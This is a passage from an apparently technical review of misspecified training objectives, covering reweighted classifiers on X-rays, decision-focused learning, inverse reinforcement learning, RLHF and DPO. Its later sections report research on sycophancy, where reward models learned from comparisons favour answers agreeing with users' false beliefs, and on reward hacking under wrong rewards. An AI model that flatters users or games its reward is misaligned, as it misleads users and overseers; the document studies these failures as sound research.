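A patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia gets a reweighted probability of 50%, the threshold at which the decision changes. If the hospital revises the costs it assigns to errors, it only has to change the weights in this formula, whereas a model trained on weighted losses would need retraining.

The formula also gives the ideal prediction under weighted log loss. A network that had learned the true probabilities exactly would therefore give the same answers by either method, so any difference in practice comes from how well each training run estimates them.

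### Tests on X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx compared the two methods. They trained one kind of network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or none, and fine-tuned another on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs. In most of the tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of each of the others. In another, they weighted each X-ray class by the inverse of its frequency. They ran each method five times and judged both by the weighted loss on test images. They also measured classification utility, which credits each correct answer with the weight of its class.

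| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights applied after | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights applied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
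| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average weighted loss in every test than training on the weighted loss itself. Except for infiltration, the worst run with weights applied afterwards beat the best run of weighted training. The benefit to the user was less consistent, as utility rose by 6% for pneumonia but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

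The pneumonia result is also based on few cases. About 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, and at that rate the test set would contain about 55 such images. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that a single image from a rare, heavily weighted class can noticeably change the utility. They also scored each run at the point in training where it did best on the test images, which inflates the scores of both methods.

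The effect seems to be smaller when there are only two classes. In *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), a network decided whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, and missed cases carried 70%, 90% or 99% of the total weight. The quality of the network's information fell when the weight was too high, but *Misaligned by Design* describes the practical effect in the two-class task as small.

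### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two parts of training. The network learns which image features distinguish the classes, and it chooses a prediction given what it has learned. Weights in the loss adjust that choice correctly, but they also change how much the loss falls when the network learns something new.

Suppose that a network's information gives an image a probability q(y) of belonging to class y, and that it makes the best prediction p(y) under the weighted loss. The slope of the remaining loss with respect to q(y) is then

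−w(y) × log p(y)

A large weight raises the first factor but also pushes p(y) towards 1, which brings the logarithm close to zero. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best prediction is 99% for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia and 99.9% for a patient with a 90% chance. The other classes have larger logarithms but tiny weights. The slopes are therefore small over most of the range, and learning to tell these two patients apart hardly lowers the loss.

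The table shows how much the average loss falls when a two-class network learns to split a group of similar patients in half. The two weights in each column add up to 1.

| What the network learns | Fall in loss, equal weights | Fall in loss, 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| A group at 50% is half at 90% and half at 10% | 0.184 | 0.009 |
| A group at 1% is half at 1.8% and half at 0.2% | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |

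Heavy weights reduce the benefit of the first discovery by a factor of 21 but slightly increase the benefit of the second. This matters for pneumonia because most patients in these data have a low chance of it. The two-class theory alone therefore doesn't predict that weighting hurts. Autor and colleagues accept that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and they expect the distortion to be worse when there are many classes.

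The result is a training gap, even though changing the loss produced it. Reweighting the probabilities is the same as adding the logarithm of each class's weight to that class's score. The last layer of these networks normally has an adjustable constant for each class, so weighted training could have produced the reweighted model. That model had a lower weighted loss, but the training run did not reach it.

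A simpler statistical explanation is that when a few examples carry much of the weight, their random peculiarities affect the result more. Similarly, in linear regression, the Gauss–Markov theorem shows that unweighted least squares gives the most precise estimates if all outcomes are equally noisy. A standard rough measure of this loss of precision is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For pneumonia, it implies that the roughly 64,000 training images are equivalent to only about 3,500 equally weighted ones.

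Autor and colleagues reply that if the statistical explanation were right, unweighted training should do better even without reweighting its predictions, and it does not. This reply is weak. Raw probabilities do badly on the weighted loss because they estimate a different quantity, as Autor and colleagues note in their appendix. Once both sets of predictions estimate the same quantity, the unweighted network does better, as the statistical explanation predicts.

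The rough measure doesn't explain everything. It gives about the same loss of precision for infiltration and for cats, but applying the weights afterwards cut the weighted loss by 1.4% for infiltration and 27% for cats. Both mechanisms may contribute. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of images would help separate their effects, because the random error should shrink with more images.

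### Training a predictor for the decision

In operations research, much of the evidence favours using the costs in training. Companies often predict unknown quantities, such as travel times, and pass them to a program that finds the cheapest plan. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting plan instead of the accuracy of the predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined a loss for this purpose, the SPO loss:

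SPO loss = true cost of the option that looks cheapest − true cost of the option that is cheapest

This loss is zero whenever the prediction leads to the right decision, as Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) stress in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, however inaccurate the prediction is. Like the error count in classification, it stays flat until the decision changes and then jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore proposed a convex surrogate called SPO+:

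SPO+ = largest value, over all options, of (true cost − 2 × predicted cost) + 2 × predicted cost of the best option − true cost of the best option

Here "the best option" means the one with the lowest true cost. In two-class classification, the SPO loss reduces to 0-1 loss and SPO+ reduces to hinge loss.

*Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (Bennouna, Amin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options, whose true costs are 1, 2 and 2, and a family of only two predictors.

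| Predicted costs | Total squared error | Option chosen | SPO loss | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1.1, 1 | 83 | Third | 1 | 19 |
| 1, 3, 100 | 9,605 | First | 0 | 0 |

The second predictor has more than a hundred times the squared error but makes the right choice. Bennouna and colleagues write that SPO+ also selects the wrong predictor here, but their formula gives the values in the table, apart from a constant, so SPO+ selects the right one.

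### A line that predicts badly and decides well

*Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) gives a set-up in which SPO+ can still fail. In a version with roads and minutes, a driver chooses between a main road and a side road. Traffic x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. On average, the side road takes 20 − 40x minutes longer than the main road when x is below 0.55, and saves 2 minutes in heavier traffic. The driver should therefore take the side road whenever x is above 0.5.

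The model family contains only straight lines. Least squares gives 8.4 − 7.4x, which falls below zero at x = 1.14, so the driver keeps to the main road too often. The line 20 − 40x crosses zero at the correct point, x = 0.5, but it predicts a saving of 60 minutes in the heaviest traffic, when the true average is 2 minutes.

| | Least-squares line | Line 20 − 40x |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in the expected difference | 17 | 813 |
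| Average minutes saved per trip | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| Average SPO+, no random variation | 2.3 | 0 |
| Average SPO+, with random variation | 4.4 | 12.3 |

The steeper line saves the most time possible, while the least-squares line loses 42% of that saving. With two options, the SPO+ loss is zero if the predicted difference has the right sign and is at least half the true size. It does not penalise overstating the difference when the sign is right, so minimising it selects the steeper line when every trip takes exactly its expected time.

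The last row adds the skewed random variation that Gupta and Huang used, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The side road is then slower on a quarter of the trips in heavy traffic. Because SPO+ is convex, it penalises the steeper line heavily for its confident predictions on those trips. Flatter lines that cross zero at 0.5 do better, but none has an average SPO+ below about 4.6, so the least-squares line still has a lower average SPO+ than every line that always chooses correctly.

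Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. The variation here is not symmetric. Bennouna and colleagues note that the result also assumes that the family contains the right predictor. That assumption fails here too, because no straight line fits this relationship.

Gupta and Huang propose a loss that stays closer to the decision cost. It measures how much the lowest predicted cost among the options changes when the predictions shift slightly in proportion to the observed costs. In the two-road example, this loss levels off away from the decision boundary, so it penalises a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. They prove that, under certain conditions, its minimiser approaches the model in the family that makes the best decisions as data accumulate, even when the family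 does not contain the true model. But the loss is not convex, so its minimiser can be hard to find.

### Experiments that make the family more wrong

Several groups have varied how far the true relationship departs from linearity. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, the advantage of training on their SPO+ loss generally grew with that departure. When the relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on SPO+ even made better decisions than a random forest, a flexible combination of decision trees.

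Gupta and Huang varied the slope of the second part of their curve, from a value that made the whole curve a straight line to zero, as in the two-road example. When the linear family was right, every method did well, with regret below 0.6% of the best achievable result after 20 examples. As the family became more wrong, SPO+ got worse almost as fast as least squares, while their own loss got worse more slowly. Putting the decision into the loss therefore helps only if the surrogate still reflects the decision's cost when the family is wrong.

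Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, simulated a company that ships goods from several depots. They fitted linear models to data whose true relationship ranged from degree 1, a straight line, to degree 4. As the degree rose, the least-squares decisions worsened the most. Their own method penalises concentrating shipments on a few routes, both in training and in the final decision. It produced the best decisions at degrees 2 to 4, although its cost predictions were less accurate than those of SPO+.

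This comparison does not isolate the effect of using the wrong model family. Each run had 56 examples for fitting and 24 for choosing settings, but the model had 60 coefficients for each of 100 shipping costs, so part of the deterioration in least squares could come from too little data. Tan and colleagues also chose the settings for least squares by prediction error but used decision quality for the other methods. In a second experiment, on investment portfolios, their method had the lowest decision loss even at degree 1, so its advantage there can't come from a nonlinear relationship.

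### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The X-ray and route results test different premises. For the X-rays, a known formula converts the ideal prediction under one loss into the ideal prediction under the other, and the network's model family includes the converted model. Ordinary training therefore loses nothing in principle and may estimate the probabilities better. For the two roads, least squares has a loss gap of 0.61 minutes per trip that more data would not reduce.

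This suggests that engineers should estimate probabilities or expected costs first and decide afterwards when the family is flexible, but train for the decision when it is restricted. Theory supports both halves if "flexible" means that the family contains the truth. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a result by Hu and colleagues (2022) that least squares can in that case approach the best decision faster than decision-focused methods. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that a decision loss filters out much of the information in the data. In the two-road example, the length of a delay in light traffic helps least squares estimate the line but hardly affects a loss that depends on which road looks faster. According to Liu, this filtering is useful when the family is wrong because it concentrates learning on what affects the decision.

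The experiments support the hypothesis less firmly. A linear model trained for the decision did better than a random forest, even though a random forest is flexible. Training for the decision helps when it reduces the loss gap by more than it increases the training gap, and both amounts depend on the project.

Cost-based training isn't always better with a restricted model family either. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies last-layer retraining, in which engineers keep a network's learned features and refit only its final linear layer. In its analysis, weighted training does better than unweighted training when the classes are mildly separated, but worse when they are far apart.

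Sometimes an engineer can also correct a restricted model after training. The driver could keep the least-squares line and take the side road whenever the predicted extra time is below 4.7 minutes instead of below zero. With that rule, the driver changes roads at x = 0.5 and always chooses correctly. The driver would have to learn the threshold from the results of past trips, because it can't be calculated from the costs alone. With several inputs, moving the threshold might not be enough, since least squares could also combine the inputs in the wrong proportions.

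None of these experiments compared both approaches on a single task while varying the flexibility of the model family. Autor and colleagues used only large networks. Gupta and Huang, and Tan and colleagues, changed the true relationship in the data but kept the model family linear. The hypothesis is a reasonable default, but the evidence does not show how flexible a model family must be, or how much data it needs, before estimating first becomes the better choice.

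Some methods combine the two approaches. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) starts from a direction halfway between the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss, then turns it towards the decision loss's gradient by an adjustable amount. Zhang and colleagues keep an ordinary prediction loss but give more weight to training examples that improve decisions on a small set of reliable data. This is meant for cases where much of the training data is corrupted and the reliable set is too small to train on alone.

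## Learning what people want from a wrong model of them

Training a system on the real harm its errors do requires someone to quantify that harm. A hospital can put a number on a missed case of pneumonia, but nobody can list everything that makes a chatbot's answer good or a driver considerate. Engineers therefore often learn a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, from what people do or choose, and then train a system to score highly on it. Learning the reward requires a model of how people's choices reflect what they want. If that model is wrong, the reward can be wrong however well it fits the choices, and the system is then trained on the wrong objective.

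### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of someone's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. In its Bayesian form,

probability of reward R given the actions ∝ prior probability of R × probability of the actions if the person wanted R

The last factor requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person who wants R would act. Most algorithms use one of three such models, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023).

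- Under optimality, the person always takes an action with the highest value, meaning the total reward they can expect after taking it and acting as well as possible from then on.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(k × value), so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The number k, called the temperature parameter, sets how consistent the person is.
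- Under maximal causal entropy, the person maximises total reward plus α times the entropy of their own choices, a measure of how random they are.

All three describe people who pursue their goals competently, apart from some noise. Real people also forget things, put things off and act on false beliefs.

### Good predictions and wrong values

An algorithm of this kind can check its predictions against the actions in its data, but it has no record of the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans argue, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, that an algorithm can therefore predict the actions well and still infer the wrong values. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

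In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors elsewhere in the model could bring its accuracy below 99%.

The same thing can happen with log loss. If the first model gives the boring task a 99% chance every day, its total log loss over the 100 days is 5.6. If the second model has the right goal but gives each day's actual action only a 94% chance because it underestimates the person's persistence, its total is 6.2. Minimising log loss then selects the first model. An assistant that acted on the reward in that model would find the person more of the boring work.

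Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the task, and so would eventually outperform a model with the wrong goal. They find this objection reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

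These problems matter when a system will use the reward in new situations or with abilities that the person lacks. If the task is only to imitate the person, a wrong reward is good enough as long as it reproduces the right actions.

### Harmless and harmful errors in the behavioural model

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so we need to know which errors an algorithm can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) assume unlimited data and ask when a learner with the wrong model still learns a reward as good as the true one. The stricter of their two standards requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that the same policies are optimal under both.

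An error in the temperature parameter k is harmless even by the stricter standard. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, k times the difference in value between them is 1. A learner that assumes k = 1 infers a difference of 1, and a learner that assumes k = 2 infers a difference of 0.5. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. An error in the weight α of the causal entropy model is harmless for the same reason.

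Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error by the looser standard. The learner still identifies the best policies correctly if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. Someone who usually picks the best action and otherwise picks at random meets this condition. The optimality model tolerates no errors by either standard.

By contrast, even a small error about how the person discounts the future can leave the learner unable to rule out a badly wrong reward. A discount factor of 0.90 means that a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes a day later. Suppose this is the person's true factor but the learner assumes 0.91. Take any reward that explains the person's behaviour under the assumed factor, and change it so that every day at the office earns 910 extra points at once and loses 1,000 the day after. At 0.91 the two changes cancel exactly,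 so the altered reward explains the behaviour equally well. At the true factor, the later loss counts for only 900 points, so each day at the office gains 10. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would raise the gain to 10,000, and the altered reward would still fit equally well under the assumed factor.

A small mistake about the consequences of actions can have a similar effect. A learner that assumes a coin is fair will calculate that a reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails averages zero. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the same reward averages 20 points per toss.

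*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large these errors can be. Its distance between two rewards runs from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, at which the two have almost nothing in common. The same holds for errors about the consequences of actions. Both results cover all three behavioural models, with a minor exception for environments in which actions have no consequences.

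Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour itself. They proved that for any behavioural model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, suppose a person is almost indifferent between options A and B. Under Boltzmann rationality with k = 1, they choose A 50.1% of the time if its value to them is 0.004 higher than B's, and 49.9% of the time if it is 0.004 lower. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, so the distance between them is large. But the distance ignores the size of a reward, and someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing by getting the wrong option.

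The discount result is more worrying, because the spurious 10 points can outweigh things the person cares about. However, it shows only that a guarantee is missing, not that typical errors are large. A learner biased towards small, simple rewards would be unlikely to choose one with offsetting payments of 910 and 1,000 points. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of allowed rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward.

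### Richer models of people

The obvious response is to model people more accurately, and Steinhardt and Evans show that this can work. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A standard model assumes that she acts optimally apart from noise, and after six days it assigns a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to her. When she does the task, the model's estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the model now treats all her behaviour as noise.

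Their alternative model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give immediate costs so much weight that starting tomorrow always seems better. That model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

This worked because Steinhardt and Evans already knew that people procrastinate and included it as a possibility. Their example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords is harder to fix. An algorithm might infer that the person likes resetting them. To avoid this mistake, a model would have to represent which strings of characters people forget.

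Researchers have also tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead of writing it by hand, but different combinations of reward and behavioural model can fit the same actions. Someone who always takes the best action under one reward behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst action under its negative. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that choosing the simplest combination does not solve this problem when all the evidence comes from a single data set. Researchers therefore need other evidence or assumptions, for example about which mistakes people are likely to make. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behavioural data with other data and examining learned rewards before relying on them.

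### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Developers of language models mostly ask people, or other models, to compare answers. A person who chooses between two answers on a screen has no hidden long-term plan for the algorithm to reconstruct. But turning the choices into a reward still requires a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

chance that answer A beats answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

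where r is the reward. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. In the first, engineers train a reward model to score answers, by minimising log loss on the comparisons. In the second, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's policy to maximise

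average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the starting policy)

The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, partly because optimising an imperfect reward too hard can make the answers worse. If the policy can take any form, the best one has a simple formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

When β is 10, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by only 1.105, compared with 2.72 when β is 1.

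### Preferences that no single score can express

Bradley–Terry gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent many patterns of preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this can reverse the sign of a learned preference. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the paper's example, a user has a false belief, and the starting model can give four answers. It gives answers a and b, which agree with the user, 10% and 50% of the time, and answers c and d, which correct the user, 30% and 10% of the time.

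The table shows how often people prefer the first answer in each pair, and the rates implied by the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit unlimited data.

| Pair | People prefer the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 49% | 43% |
| a and c | 41% | 40% |
| a and d | 13% | 50% |
| b and c | 36% | 47% |
| b and d | 98% | 58% |
| c and d | 6% | 61% |

Most people prefer b to d, d to c and c to b. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because b would need a higher score than itself. The fit is closest to the truth for the pair a and c, and badly wrong for all three pairs that involve d. Because d is a rare answer, those pairs count for little in the loss.

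Shapira and colleagues measure people's bias towards agreement as the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, weighted by how often the starting model gives each answer. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average exactly equals the learned reward for agreeing answers minus that for correcting answers. Here the average is +0.316, but the learned reward is 0.066 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Optimising this reward lightly would make the model slightly less sycophantic, even though people favoured agreement by this measure. Swapping the labels "agree" and "correct" gives the more worrying case, in which people lean towards correction but the reward is higher for agreement.

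Whether people in the example are biased towards agreement depends on the measure. Agreeing answers win only about 48% of the time across the mixed pairs, weighted in the same way. The average log-odds are positive because b beats d 98% of the time, and that pair's log-odds of 3.9 outweigh several milder losses. Judged by win rate, the learned reward points in the right direction.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign cannot reverse if the bias is large enough compared with the errors in the fit. But the threshold rises steeply when some preferences are nearly unanimous. The guarantee gives little protection in this example, because the average log-odds would have to exceed about 8.8, a win rate of 99.98%.

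A reward can be sycophantic even when the model of choice is correct. If raters prefer agreement and Bradley–Terry describes their choices perfectly, the reward model will learn that preference correctly. The mistake is then using raters' approval as the target, much like using health-care costs to stand for needs. In tests of public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. Some of that difference could come from style, because they produced the agreeing and correcting answers with different instructions.

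### Direct preference optimisation

The second stage of RLHF is expensive, since the language model has to generate many new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 to avoid it. Their derivation rearranges the formula for the best policy to give the reward in terms of that policy:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

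The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The chance that A beats B then depends only on the probabilities that the new and starting policies give to the two answers. Engineers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons by minimising log loss, without a separate reward model. The quantity β × log(new probability / starting probability) is called the implicit reward.

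The derivation assumes that the policy can give any probabilities to any answers. A real language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when the true reward lies outside that part. They proved that, with unlimited data, it chooses the policy that minimises

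sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × (divergence of the policy's implied win rate from the true win rate)

The result is again the closest member of a wrong family. It depends on which pairs of answers people compared, just as the line fitted to a parabola depended on where the data came from.

### Three responses and unlimited clean data

Gopalan and colleagues use three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, to show how badly this can go. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. People choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the comparisons are unlimited, but nearly all are between the first and third responses.

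The implicit rewards, relative to response 3, are βθ, −βθ and 0. Whatever θ is, responses 1 and 2 must therefore lie on opposite sides of response 3, although both are truly better than it. The comparisons show that response 1 beats response 3 by a reward of 1, so DPO sets βθ to 1. With β = 10, θ is 0.1. This raises the probability of response 1 and lowers that of response 2, which is the best response but hardly appears in the data. The expected reward falls to

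(1 × e^0.1 + 2 × e^−0.1) / (e^0.1 + e^−0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.968

Other mixtures of comparisons lead to different policies, even though the true rewards and the family are the same.

| Comparisons used | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 1.000 |
| Nearly all between 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 30.1% | 0.968 |
| Nearly all between 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 35.0% | 1.017 |
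| Nearly all between 2 and 3 | −0.200 | 40.2% | 1.073 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.043 | 34.8% | 1.014 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −0.053 | 35.1% | 1.018 |

The policy trained on responses 2 and 3 has the highest expected reward, but it scores worse on the RLHF objective than the starting policy does. It gains 0.073 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.132 for moving away from the starting policy.

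The last row shows that a policy in the same one-parameter family improves on the starting policy. DPO's failure here is therefore partly due to a loss gap, which more data of the same kind would not close.

DPO lowers the expected reward whenever more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3 and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. If people instead compared pairs of responses drawn from the starting policy, as Gopalan and colleagues assume in their general set-up, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the reward. The risk is greater when engineers reuse comparisons of answers that other models wrote, because they have little control over which pairs appear.

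### A repair and its tests

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a version of DPO that adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response during training. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the comparisons by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not affect RLHF, as calculated for small changes to the policy.

In the three-response example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. Adding equal amounts to both rewards gives RLHF no reason to move θ in either direction, because any increase in one response's probability comes with an almost equal decrease in the other's. Call the shared offset s, and keep response 3 at zero. Matching the true rewards then requires

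10θ + s = 1 and −10θ + s = 2

The solution is s = 1.5 and θ = −0.05. This fits all three pairs perfectly, so it no longer matters which pair is most common. The expected reward is 1.017, almost the same as with RLHF. The data must still include some comparisons with response 2, because comparisons between 1 and 3 alone give only the first equation.

The fix is less exact for real language models. The method gives each answer in the training data an offset and enforces the restriction approximately, one batch at a time. When a model has far more weights than a batch has answers, the only offsets that satisfy the restriction exactly may be zero, which would make the method identical to DPO. The implementation deliberately keeps the offsets away from zero, so the proof for the ideal version does not fully cover it.

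Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three small open models. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects. They trained the model either on other questions from the same set or on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons. IPO and DPOP are earlier variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
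| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A separate test measured how often each model gave the better of two answers a higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training with DPO on UltraFeedback reduced accuracy on one benchmark by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

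These gains are large, but they don't establish that the offsets work by correcting misspecification, since extra adjustable numbers could help in other ways. The best evidence for the proposed mechanism is that AuxDPO's advantage was pronounced when training could change only the last layer or a small set of added weights, which narrows the policy family. The two main comparisons also leave out two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to match, so the claim that it matches RLHF rests on the theory.

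### Whether the problem is specific to DPO

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of DPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that it is equivalent to RLHF only if the best RLHF policy makes the answers people prefer more likely than the alternatives. For example, if the starting model gives a better answer 1% of the time and a worse one 99% of the time, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, DPO can lower its loss and still leave the worse answer far more likely.

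The example is sound, but it applies equally to both methods. The best RLHF policy multiplies the better answer's odds by 2.72, which raises its probability to 2.7%. With unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted policy, DPO reaches the same 2.7%. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF would also leave the worse answer more likely here, and regard this as the optimal trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model. Their objection is better read as a criticism of the objective that both methods share. To make the better answer the more likely one, a user would have to lower β or start from a better model.

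A restricted policy family can also cause problems for reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training where an automatic check marks each answer as valid or invalid. The ideal policy would never give an invalid answer and would keep the starting model's probabilities for valid ones, scaled up to add to 1. For some starting models and simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match that policy, and the best such model may differ greatly from it.

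But RLHF with an accurate reward, unlike DPO, guarantees that the optimal policy's expected reward is no lower than the starting policy's. The starting policy belongs to the family and has a penalty of zero, so the policy that maximises reward minus penalty must score at least as well. Since the penalty is never negative, that policy's expected reward must also be at least as high. In the three-response example, DPO produced a policy with a lower expected reward than the starting policy.

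That protection depends on the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF, DPO and online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. Shi, Song and colleagues found that each method can outperform the others, depending on whether the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified. Online DPO can do best when the reward model and the policy have equivalent restrictions. They also constructed a case with a sparse reward in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn an effective reward model.

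The three-response example shows how RLHF can lose its advantage. Suppose the reward model is as limited as the policy, so it must give responses 1 and 2 opposite scores and response 3 a score of zero. Trained on the same comparisons, nearly all between 1 and 3, it learns rewards of about 1, −1 and 0. The second stage then maximises these rewards correctly and arrives at θ = 0.1, the same policy that DPO produced.

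## Reward misspecification compared with loss misspecification

A reward is misspecified when it ranks behaviours differently from how its designers intended. Maximising a reward is the same calculation as minimising its negative, so a misspecified reward is much like any other misspecified loss. Two differences make it hard to detect. The policy's own actions determine which situations the reward scores, and the reward is often itself the output of an earlier training run.

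### The argument that a wrong reward is a wrong loss

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in steps. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

J(policy) = average of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

Here R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Grouping the terms by situation gives the same total in another form:

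J(policy) = sum over all states and actions of (expected discounted visits × reward)

A chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt is the simplest case, with a single step.

The argument has three premises:

- Raising J is the same as lowering −J, so −J is a training loss, and the policies that training can produce are the model family.
- The designers' intent gives every policy a cost, which is the task loss.
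- If the reward is wrong, the policy that maximises it does markedly worse on the task than another policy in the family would.

It is valid to treat −J as a loss, and the designers' intent does not have to be a reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that rewards based on the current state and action cannot express every ranking of policies, but a task loss can be any cost. The last premise is the weak one, because a reward can rank policies wrongly and still put the right one first.

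A wrong reward is a wrong loss only for some sets of policies, as an example of a cleaning robot from the same paper shows. Suppose that a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the reward is 1 for each room. If the robot has time to clean all three rooms, the mistake is harmless, because doing so is best under both the reward and the owner's values. If its battery lasts only long enough for either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen, training leads it to clean the attic and bedroom, because the reward is 2 rather than 1. The owner values those two rooms at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3, so the loss gap is 0.5.

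### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted wrong rewards into three types, with examples from a city that wants short journeys and little hard acceleration:

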